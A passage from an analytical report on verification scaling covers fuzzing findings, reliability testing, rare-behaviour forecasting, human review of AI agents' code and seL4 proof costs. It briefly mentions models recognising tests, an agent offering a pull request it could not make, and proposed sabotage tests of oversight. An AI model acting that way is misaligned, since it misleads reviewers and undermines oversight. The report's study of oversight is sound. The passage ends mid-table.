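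The data so far support a large fall in the starting cost, but these experiments don't measure the growth rate, since every target contained at least one flaw and each run needed only one crash. To measure it, researchers would have to keep one model searching the same programs and record the cost of finding the second, tenth and hundredth flaw. A rising share of repeat findings would also suggest that a search is running out of new flaws. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,654, but this may only reflect when Anthropic labelled them.

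Repairs have not kept up with findings. Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings between the two analyses but recorded only 15 more fixes. The 217 fixes in November amount to 0.6% of all findings, but maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives another 4,866 findings that maintainers had received, so about 4% of reported flaws had been fixed. Cornelißen considers VulnCheck's criticism only partly justified, and notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products. Later in November, EconoTimes gave a higher count of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 vulnerabilities, or 12%.

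Some reports also take up maintainers' time without leading to a repair. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. AI developers are likely to face the same problem if they use models to search other models for bad behaviour. The search may become very cheap, but people will still have to decide which findings matter and what to do about them.

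### The rule of three

Engineers also do reliability testing, because they can't tell from a list of faults how often a system will fail in use. The best possible result is a run with no failures, and a simple rule gives the failure rate that this result excludes.

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

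(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Halving the bound only doubles the number of trials needed, but testing is still difficult when safety requirements are extremely strict.

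The best-known requirement comes from civil aviation, where critical systems should have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This sounds excessive, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Treating each hour as a trial, the rule of three gives these test times:

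| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per thousand hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

Butler and Finelli made this case at NASA in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using an even stricter requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that only just met this requirement would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. They concluded that no practical amount of testing could establish such reliability.

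Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a system has run without failing. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. The chance of it lasting as long again is therefore one half, so the observer needs to have seen a billion hours without failure for even a 50% chance of a billion more.

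A single failure raises the 95% bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Engineers will fix the fault, but the fix might introduce a new one, and only another long clean run would show that it hadn't. Debugging also has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command-and-control system whose estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130, while total test time rose from 6,380 units to 74,364. Reliability improved 3.7-fold for 11.7 times the testing, so test time grew as roughly the 1.9th power of reliability. As with fuzzing, the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first, and the remaining ones each contribute little. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

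### Ways to need less testing

Before testing begins, engineers already know how a system was built and how well similar systems have worked, but this helps less than one might hope. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and an observer had no prior view of it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives an 11-in-12 chance that the next product will succeed too. That leaves an 8% chance of failure, far above one in a billion. Their calculations also show that someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a typical life of a million hours has to believe in roughly that figure before the test begins, so nearly all of the confidence comes from that earlier belief.

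Accelerated testing can work for systems that are idle for long periods, because the tests can skip the idle time. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing a device to their aviation requirement would take only 1.3 years if the device receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. But a flight-control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to skip.

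Running many copies at once divides the calendar time needed for testing by the number of copies. Butler and Finelli thought that the cost of fault-tolerant aircraft systems would rarely allow more than ten. Products already in use have far more copies running. American telephone switches, for example, had a record of less than three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But such a record only becomes available after deployment, when users have already borne the risk.

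Redundancy offers another way to avoid testing for extreme reliability. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every output and each fails once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs, and engineers can check the one-in-a-million figure with a feasible test. However, programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that failures can be correlated strongly enough to invalidate the calculation and still be too rare for a century of testing to reveal.

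Regulators have dealt with this in different ways. The aviation guidance of the time set no numerical target for software errors because no available method could support one, and relied on good practice. British nuclear guidelines capped the reliability that designers could claim for safety software at one failure per 10,000 demands, so other safety mechanisms had to provide the rest. By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure would support that claim. Some later requirements were stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability of one in a billion per demand, a hundred times stricter than the figure for the Sizewell B plant 20 years earlier.

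The same article rejects a fixed numerical limit on testing. Computers had become much faster and cheaper, so engineers could simulate far more operation than in 1990. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) also argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that as the amount of testing stops being the obstacle, other doubts become the main concern, such as whether the oracle judges test results correctly.

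Language models are an extreme example of this shift. For a chatbot, each trial is one request rather than an hour of operation, and developers can run many copies at once. If 100,000 copies each answer one request per second, they will finish three billion requests in a little over eight hours. The 340,000 years of testing time is therefore not an obstacle for short answers, but it remains a concern for agents whose tasks take hours or days.

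Judging three billion answers is much harder. If an automated oracle wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, it will produce 300,000 false alarms, which would take people 5,000 hours to review at a minute each. If the oracle catches only half of the real failures, a run of n requests with no detected failure supports an upper bound on the failure rate of 6/n instead of 3/n. If nobody knows what share it catches, the run supports no bound. The test requests must also resemble real use, which is doubtful if the model can recognise a test.

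### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

Littlewood and Strigini saw a further difficulty in software's lack of anything like a safety margin. An engineer can overload a beam and measure how close it comes to breaking, but passing a test usually doesn't show how close a program came to failing. Language models, however, produce text by sampling from probabilities, so researchers can measure how likely a bad answer was even when the model gave a good one.

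Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict failures across far more queries than they test. For each query in a sample, they estimate the probability that the model will show a particular behaviour, such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries increases, so they can fit the trend on a small sample and extend it. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had used.

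*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies outputs too rare to appear in an ordinary random sample. One method searches for inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for oversampling them. Another extrapolates from the model's activations. Both did better than simple random sampling, and the first did best, but the experiments used only small models.

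These methods could greatly reduce the amount of testing needed, provided the test queries come from the same mix as the real ones and the researchers know which behaviour to look for. Butler and Finelli's objection to reliability models also applies here. A method that accurately predicts moderately rare failures may still be wrong about extremely rare ones, and directly checking a forecast for a billion queries would take about a billion queries.

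## Human code review before and after AI agents

Computers can run billions of tests, but at most software companies a person still reads a change before it joins the code base. Review records are therefore the most direct evidence of how human reviewers cope with a growing amount of work. They go back to 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM made code inspection a formal procedure, and they now cover periods before and after AI agents began writing much of the code.

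### How fast people can read code

Fagan's procedure was deliberately slow. Each member of a small team studied the code alone, then the team went through it together at about 100 to 150 lines an hour. At 125 lines an hour, a team of four spends 32 person-hours in meetings per thousand lines. Fagan's evidence, in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976), came from comparisons on industrial projects without random assignment.

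Kemerer and Paulk came closer to a controlled study in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009). They used records from a training course in which programmers wrote assigned programs and logged their time and defects, and they adjusted statistically for differences in ability. Reviews done at 200 lines of code an hour or less found more than half of the defects. But the programs were small, and the programmers reviewed their own work.

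The code review figures that engineers quote most often come from SmartBear, which sells review software. Its 2006 study covered 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code at Cisco. When reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour, 87% of their reviews found fewer defects per thousand lines than average. SmartBear advised reviewers to read at most 400 lines at a time. However, nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so fast reviews may have found little because they were careless or because the code was simple. The number of lines is also used to calculate both speed and defect density, which exaggerates the pattern. If two reviewers each spend an hour and find three defects, the one with the longer change will look both faster and less effective.

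*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski et al., 2018) reports from Google's own logs that the median reviewer there handled four changes a week and spent 2.6 hours on them, or roughly 40 minutes per change. Half of all changes modified 24 lines or fewer. These figures don't show how many defects the reviewers found.

If people read at a fixed speed, review hours grow in proportion to the number of lines (an exponent of 1). At 200 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks, to read the 100,000-line compiler that Anthropic's agents built in two weeks. A company can cut those hours by telling reviewers to read faster, but the older studies suggest that they would then miss more defects. None of those studies measured the effect well enough to give a reliable estimate of how many more.

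### What happened when firms adopted agents

The largest study of how agents affect review is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). They use records of engineers' code submissions, completed tasks and calendars from Jellyfish, whose software helps employers track their engineers' work. Firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton can compare the change at firms that had just adopted them with the change over the same months at firms that hadn't.

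This comparison only works if both groups would have developed similarly without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and small trials delay adoption by very different amounts, for reasons mostly unrelated to how fast a firm is growing. They also separate assistants, which suggest code while a person works, from agents, which can complete long tasks with little help. In the August 2026 version of the paper, assistants increased the number of pull requests by 5%, which was not statistically significant, and agents increased it by 23%.

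The November revision covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, a sample that Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), an episode of a German podcast on software architecture, also discusses. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives these estimates from it:

| Measure | Change after a firm adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
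| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Duration of the review once it starts | +58.5% |
| Comments per pull request | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

The number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, but their average length rose by only about 6%. Comments per pull request rose by 38.6%, so the total number of comments rose by 88%, and the number per line of code by about 31%. This does not fit well with the claim that reviewers started to approve everything, which Woodruff had made about most teams only days earlier and withdrew after reading the paper. Some of the extra comments may have come from software, since 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools by then, but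 people still wrote most of the comments.

These figures give a rough scaling exponent for review labour. Measured against pull requests, it is

ln 1.434 / ln 1.357 ≈ 1.2

and measured against lines of code, it is

ln 1.434 / ln 1.44 ≈ 1.0

So review labour grew slightly faster than the number of changes. It grew about as fast as the amount of code, which is what would happen if reviewers read at a fixed speed.

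Both exponents are crude because they come from a single increase of about 40%, which is a very small range for predicting what happens when output grows tenfold. Each also comes from dividing one uncertain estimate by another. Between August and November, the estimated increase in pull requests went from 23% to 35.7%, as Chen and Stratton added five months of data and the sample fell from 718 firms to 655. If pull requests had grown by 23%, the same increase in review labour would imply an exponent of 1.7.

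The choice of measure matters even more. If review duration were used to measure work, total review work would have risen by 115%, with an exponent of 2.5 against pull requests. Duration is a poor measure of work because a review stays open while its author sleeps or sits in a meeting, but many companies track only duration. The three time estimates in the table don't add up exactly, since total time rose by less than either of its parts. Chen and Stratton presumably estimated each one separately.

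Engineers produced more code without causing more bug reports, which is some evidence that the quality of review held up. Woodruff cautions that firms that pay for analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports is a poor measure of outages. In one of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, an engineer described outages caused by AI-generated code, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all such code. Bugs can also take months to surface, and many firms had adopted agents only recently.

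Completed tasks rose much less than code did. In August, Chen and Stratton had ruled out an increase above 12%, so the later estimate of 13.7% suggests either that agents improved or that the measurement is unstable. A separate study by economists at MIT and Wharton, which followed 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026, found a much wider gap. Developers who adopted agents that work alongside them wrote 741% more lines and opened 65% more pull requests, but published only 20% more releases, according to 虎嗅网's *MIT与沃顿研究：AI编码智能体显著提升代码量但发布版本仅增20%* (2026), an article from a Chinese business-news site. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood attributes the gap to the steps that people still carry out after the code is written.

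The two studies measure adoption differently, which explains part of the difference in size. Chen and Stratton count a whole firm as having adopted the tools, including engineers who rarely use them, while the other study follows individual developers. Even so, lines of code can't be a good measure of review work if they grow more than eightfold while pull requests grow by 65%. Each pull request would then contain about five times as much code, and nobody reads that much more at the old speed, so either much of the additional code needs little reading or people don't read it.

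### Deciding which changes people need to read

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average pull request that a person submitted and merged at Meta grew by 105.9% in significant lines of code in one year. The number of pull requests per developer rose by 51%, and agents account for more than 80% of that rise. Together these figures imply about three times as much code per developer, which would take about three times as many hours to review at a fixed reading speed. Review labour at the Jellyfish firms rose by only 43%. The share of Meta's pull requests reviewed within 24 hours fell, though Meta doesn't say by how much, and some large groups had thousands waiting.

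Meta's answer is a system called RADAR, which approves some changes without any human review. It first sorts them by origin:

- Some scripts make a fully specified change across the code base, such as replacing one function name with another. People approve the script once, and RADAR then accepts everything it produces.
- Where a language model writes each change, RADAR has to check every change separately.
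- Meta also has an agent that works from stored prompts for routine jobs, such as deleting unused code. Each prompt needs a clean record over the previous 60 days, with no production incidents and few reversals, and has a daily limit on the number of changes.
- Changes that people write qualify only if the author has enough experience and the code isn't in a restricted area.

Changes that need an individual check go through three filters, and a person reviews any change that fails one of them. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code covered by financial-reporting law. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. For changes by people, only the safest 5% pass by default. The limit is 20% for unproven AI sources and 50% for stored prompts with a good record. Finally, a language model reads the code and must classify every part of it as a safe type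 of change, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Approved changes from automated sources take effect only after a set period, during which a person can object.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and at its peak it reviewed 25,000 a day. Engineers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as common. Changes also spent 35% less time in review. Meta reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so this presumably means that changes with human reviewers took several times as long.

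RADAR selects changes because they are safe, so an incident rate one-fiftieth of that for other changes doesn't show that its review is as good as a person's. In an example Meta gives, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then be 13.5 times as likely as the rest to cause an incident, before any review. The one-fiftieth figure also counts more than 200,000 changes that RADAR reviewed but didn't merge. Even if none of those took effect and all the incidents came from the rest, the rate would still be only about a thirty-first of the rate for other changes. RADAR is evidently good at finding low-risk changes, but to compare its review with a person's, Meta would have to send similar changes at random to RADAR or to human reviewers.

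Meta reports that experts examined the incidents caused by RADAR's changes and concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If they are right, human review of these changes would not have reduced incidents, though it might have had other benefits.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues for abandoning human review altogether. It claims that agents can serve every stated purpose of review at lower cost, and that requiring people to approve agents' code gives little assurance and can't keep pace with the volume. The first claim depends on how well models check other models. The second is easier to test on existing data, and Chen and Stratton's results count against its strongest form, since review at those firms became slower without any visible increase in bugs. Meta's approach is a compromise in which people read fewer changes but can spend longer on each.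 If RADAR always handles the same share of changes, the hours people spend on the rest will still grow at the same rate as before, and the exponent will fall only if that share keeps rising.

### Easier changes or thinner checking

Several studies suggest that people check agents' code lightly. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looks at reviewers who see a lot of it and describes rising approval and declining scrutiny. This pattern may arise because agents mostly receive easy jobs, which need less checking, or because reviewers have stopped looking closely. An overseer should worry only about the second explanation.

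Some evidence supports the first. For *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) collected hundreds of thousands of pull requests by agents and found that the code was structurally simpler than people's. Projects also accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's, which would be surprising if reviewers were approving them with little scrutiny.

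*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) tested the second explanation with data from the same project, following 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, which is consistent with complacency, but so did the reviews of 228 developers in repositories where agents were not active. Without this control group, the change would have been wrongly attributed to agents. Developers who worked with agents also tested slightly more and wrote 76.8% longer descriptions of their changes.

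Awan's control repositories may still contain AI-written code, because a developer can paste it in from a chatbot without an agent's name appearing on the pull request. AI could therefore be contributing to the wider trend, in which case the comparison would understate its effect. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a fall in review time as proof that agents make people careless.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations between reviewers and code authors in 300 open-source projects. Each conversation was attached to a particular block of changed code. When people reviewed AI-written code, the conversations were 11.8% longer than when they reviewed human-written code. Since the average for human-written code was only 1.76 comments, the difference is about one additional comment in every five conversations. The count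 also includes the agents' own replies, so longer conversations don't necessarily mean more careful checking. In one 16-comment exchange, an agent offered to open a separate pull request, then admitted when asked about it that it couldn't. The reviewer complained about the empty offer, which had taken up their time without making the code any safer.

Reviewers also asked less often about the purpose or context of AI-written code, in 17% of their comments compared with 31% for human-written code. They may have been less curious about why an agent had done something, or they may have doubted that it could give a useful answer. After the first round of human comments, 17.5% of reviews of AI-written code led to a related change, compared with 47.6% for human-written code. The sample of people reviewing AI-written code is small, with 6,519 conversations. More importantly, approving a change without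 commenting leaves no conversation, so this dataset can't show how often people approve agents' code without reading it.

The number of review comments per thousand lines of code takes silent approvals into account. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) applies this measure to leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The projects produced more code, people made fewer comments per line, and the rate was far lower still for accounts that automated systems used to submit code. Chen and Stratton's figures, by contrast, imply a 31% rise.

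Comments per thousand lines can fall even when reviewers are working harder. Suppose a project goes from 10,000 lines and 50 comments a month to 30,000 lines and 75 comments. Its reviewers write 50% more comments, but the rate falls from 5 to 2.5. Each line gets less protection if the new code is as risky as the old, but the fall may be harmless if the new code is mostly generated tests and configuration files. Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer can read for an hour and find nothing to say, or make ten remarks about variable names and miss a security hole. A falling rate is best treated as a reason to investigate, and interpreting it requires a breakdown by type of code.

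Accounts from AI companies suggest that people there are checking code less closely. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Individual remarks and company figures like these don't show how many defects get through. But they concern the organisations whose code matters most for AI oversight, which have automated more of their work than the typical Jellyfish customer.

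Easier changes explain Meta's low incident rates well, since its system was built to find such changes. Ordinary firms mostly show neither easier changes nor thinner checking, because review there became longer and more detailed. In AI research the evidence leans towards thinner checking, but it is the weakest of the three and measures comments instead of missed defects.

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would insert known defects into agents' and people's changes of similar size and difficulty, and record what share the reviewers caught. If reviewers caught the same share in both, the lighter treatment of agents' changes elsewhere would probably reflect easier work. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and colleagues, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage the company's research and checks whether the sabotage is detected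 by its oversight. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed hidden defects, which suggests that comments and review times would be poor substitutes for such an experiment.

### Why reviewers are hard to add

Pull requests at the Jellyfish firms waited about 60% longer for a reviewer after agents arrived, even though engineers should have had time to spare. For an engineer who had spent 20 hours a week on coding and three on review, the estimated changes in labour would save about 4.5 hours of coding and add only 1.3 hours of review.

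Part of the reason is that the engineers with free time often don't know the code that needs review. According to Woodruff, 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data came from someone who already knew the code. A reviewer has to judge whether a change fits the rest of the program, including its unwritten assumptions, which a newcomer would have to learn first. So the number of people who know each part of the code limits how much review a company can do, even if it has thousands of engineers.

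Suppose three people understand a payment system and can each spend six hours a week on reviews. At 40 minutes per change, they can review 27 changes a week. If agents help the rest of the company submit 37 a week, the queue grows by ten a week, and engineers from other teams can't help much because they don't know the system. A fourth reviewer would raise the limit to 36, but would first have to learn the system, most likely from the three reviewers who are already behind. Bodkin and colleagues suggest allowing two months for someone to rebuild an understanding of an important system after its expert leaves. That figure is a proposed deadline, not a measurement, but if it is about right, learning a system takes far longer than starting more agents, which takes minutes.

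Agents can also reduce the number of people who know the code. Engineers learn a system by writing parts of it and by reviewing what others write. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to work with an unfamiliar programming library understood it less well afterward. Automated review takes away some of the chances to learn by reviewing. Adams and colleagues consider that loss acceptable for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but they warn that this may change as RADAR takes on more. A company that speeds up review now could therefore have fewer qualified reviewers in a few years.

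Chen and Stratton simulate how much the review bottleneck could limit software output over five years. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%, to 2.8 times the level in the first case. The projections come from a model of software production fitted to a period when agents were changing quickly, so the gap between them is more informative than either number.

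Woodruff worries about how managers will respond to that gap. A company can speed up review with smaller changes, better tests and tools that help people understand a change. It can also approve more changes automatically or reward employees for short approval times. All of these reduce approval time, so a manager who tracks only that number can't tell whether anyone still understands the code.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the understanding directly through "comprehension audits." Independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of research or engineering work to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the company has to hold back any release that depends on the work until they can. The auditors examine only a random sample, whose required size can be calculated with the same arithmetic that underlies the rule of three. When a quarter of contributions would fail,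 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the same confidence takes 90 audits. The total number of contributions makes no difference, so a company whose agents produce ten times as much work needs no more audits to notice a widespread loss of understanding, though each audit may take longer if the contributions are larger. Audits are much less useful for finding rare problems. If only 1% of contributions would fail, 17 audits have about a 16% chance of finding a failure.

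## Formal proof written by people

Formal proof avoids the limits of sampling, but someone has to write the proof. The best records of how much work that takes come from seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers in Australia proved correct in 2009 and have kept re-proving as it changes.

### The seL4 proof

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved as much as they could, including device drivers, into ordinary programs outside the kernel. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code does only what a formal specification allows. The kernel therefore never crashes, loops forever or follows an invalid pointer, whatever program calls it.

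The proof has two steps, which the team calls refinements. An abstract specification describes what each call to the kernel does but leaves out how. A more detailed "executable" specification, translated automatically from a Haskell prototype, adds the data structures and algorithms. The first refinement shows that the executable specification behaves only in ways the abstract one allows, and the second shows that the C code behaves only in ways the executable specification allows.

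| Part | Lines | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including the kernel's design | 5,700 | 2 person-years |
| C code | 8,700 | 2 person-months |
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | 4 person-months |
| Executable specification | 13,000 | 3 person-months |
| First refinement proof | 110,000 | 8 person-years |
| Second refinement proof | 55,000 | 3 person-years |
| General tools, libraries and generated proofs | about 35,000 | 9 person-years |

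The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code were correct. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C. Before the second refinement began, using the kernel and adapting it to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code. The proof work then uncovered another 144.

People usually say the seL4 proof took 20 person-years and is 200,000 lines long. Nine of those years went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, so the proof itself took 11. Without the libraries and some software-generated proofs, it is 165,000 lines long. Kleppmann used the 20 person-years to estimate half a person-day of proof work per line of code. Using 11 person-years instead gives just over a quarter of a day.

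The verification burden needs a similar correction. Dougherty's *please measure verification burden* gets a burden of 5 by dividing 20 person-years by 4. But the 4 comes from SLOCCount, a tool that estimates a program's cost from its length. The team actually spent 2.2 person-years on the kernel.

| Proof effort counted | Burden with the actual 2.2 person-years | Burden with the estimated 4 person-years |
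|---|---|---|
| 20 person-years, including general tools | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| 11 person-years, seL4 proof only | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 6 person-years, the team's forecast for another kernel | 2.7 | 1.5 |

Dougherty's 5 is therefore about right for a team that already has the tools, though only by coincidence. A team that has to build the tools first has a burden of about 9. Both figures depend on how efficiently the programmers worked. A group in Karlsruhe spent about 6 person-years writing a comparable kernel, and dividing 11 by 6 gives a burden of less than 2.

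The team's own comparisons vary too. *Proof Engineering* (Klein, 2016) puts the cost at two to three times that of high-quality embedded software, while *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) puts it at about five times. Proof looks cheaper when compared with security certification. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) calculates $362 per line for building and proving seL4, against a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a certification level that gives less assurance. Their 2009 paper gave the rule of thumb as $10,000, which they later called a typo.

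### From code size to proof effort

To find out how the cost grows with size, researchers measured three separate links within seL4 and a few other projects.

The first link is between the size of the specification and the size of the code. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013) traced the code behind each call that programs can make to seL4 and compared its line count with that of the specification. The relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of 0.95 between the executable specification and the C code. Function points, which some COCOMO users convert to lines of code, had a correlation of only 0.19 with the size of the C code.

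Effort is also roughly proportional to the length of the proof. In *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014), a straight line fitted to nine projects around seL4 accounts for about 91% of the variation in effort (R² = 0.914). The relationship was also linear across 24 individual contributions, but with a significantly different slope. The number of lines of proof an engineer can write in a week therefore doesn't carry over easily from one setting to another.

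The exponent of 2 comes from the remaining link, between the size of a statement and the size of its proof. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, analysed 15,018 lemmas (smaller results that lead up to a main theorem) from four parts of the seL4 work and two projects in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs. They measured the size of a statement by counting the distinct definitions needed, directly or indirectly, to state it. They measured the size of its proof by counting the lines needed to prove it, including those for every lemma it relies on in the same project.

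Proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size in five of the six projects. The exception was seL4's confidentiality proof. Many of its lemmas mentioned the whole abstract specification, which gave them a statement size of about 2,000 definitions, but their claims were so general that the proofs were very short. The researchers therefore added an "idealised" size, which leaves out definitions the finished proof never uses. For example, "C or not C" is true whatever C means. If C takes 303 definitions to state, the lemma has a raw size of 305 but an idealised size of 2, for "or" and "not".

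Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, gives the results for both measures:

| Project | Lemmas | R², raw size | R², idealised size | Coefficient of size², idealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 invariants | 2,790 | 0.845 | 0.937 | 0.043 |
| seL4 first refinement | 4,143 | 0.724 | 0.799 | 0.017 |
| seL4 access control | 724 | 0.735 | 0.889 | 0.006 |
| seL4 confidentiality | 1,665 | 0.154 | 0.730 | 0.008 |
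| JinjaThreads (a model of a Java-like language) | 5,215 | 0.457 | 0.694 | 0.117 |
| SAT solver (a program for logic puzzles) | 481 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 4.123 |

All six projects fit a quadratic curve once the sizes are idealised, but the coefficients differ by a factor of almost 700, and by a factor of seven within seL4 alone. Knowing the exponent therefore isn't enough to predict a proof's length. The idealised size is also known only after the proof is finished. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* suggests that an engineer could approximate it beforehand by removing obviously irrelevant definitions, but the study didn't test this.

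The fitted curves are rough. In four of the six projects, the equation gives a negative proof length for some small statements. In three, it gives less than half the actual length for the main theorem. Straight lines and exponential curves fitted far worse than quadratics, and cubic curves fitted slightly better. Matichuk dismisses the cubic because its leading coefficient is extremely small. This is a weak reason, since a coefficient of 0.00001 would still add 10,000 lines for a statement with 1,000 definitions.

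The number of lemmas also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 15,018 observations are far from independent. Each proof's size includes the lemmas it relies on, so thousands of data points share many of the same lines.

A follow-up by Blanchette and colleagues, which *Provably Trustworthy Systems* summarises, applied the same method to the whole archive. The quadratic fit had an R² above 0.7 in only about 50 of roughly 200 entries. Most of the entries that fit best were proofs about software, so the pattern may be common there, but it isn't a general law of formal proof.

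Invariants are a plausible reason for software to behave this way. Much of the seL4 proof concerns these conditions, which have to hold before and after every call to the kernel. One is that every backward link in the scheduler's queue points to the right neighbour. The team had to prove that the code that changes the queue preserves this condition and that no other code in the kernel could break it. It proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the first refinement. If a larger kernel also needs more invariants, the work grows with the amount of code multiplied by the number of invariants, much as changes and tests multiplied at Google, except that people had to write these proofs.

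Together, the three links suggest that proof effort grows with the square of code size. But the link between code and specification counts lines of specification, while the quadratic link counts the definitions in a lemma, and nobody has shown that these two measures grow together.

### Proof-to-code ratios

Research papers often compare verified systems by the number of lines of proof per line of code. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's designers, objects to this on the microkerneldude blog, in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025). Heiser's example is a function that sorts a list of numbers. An engineer could prove that the output is a list of the right length in ascending order, but a function that always returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. If the engineer also required every number in the output to come from the input, the function could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. To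 rule that out, the engineer must also prove that each number appears equally often in both lists. Each added condition makes the proof longer while the code stays the same, so a high ratio may mean only that the engineer proved more.

seL4 itself illustrates the point. It had 19 lines of proof per line of code in 2009. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* reports more than 600,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C, or 60 to one, because the team had gone on to prove security properties and other results. The engineers hadn't become three times less efficient.

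Heiser collected the sizes of six verified systems. In the first three, people guided the proofs step by step. In the other three, people wrote annotations and an automatic prover completed the proofs. The last column below shows proof size divided by the square of specification size, a fairer comparison if proof size grows quadratically with specification size.

| System | Code (thousand lines) | Specification (thousand lines) | Proof (thousand lines) | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
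|---|---|---|---|---|---|
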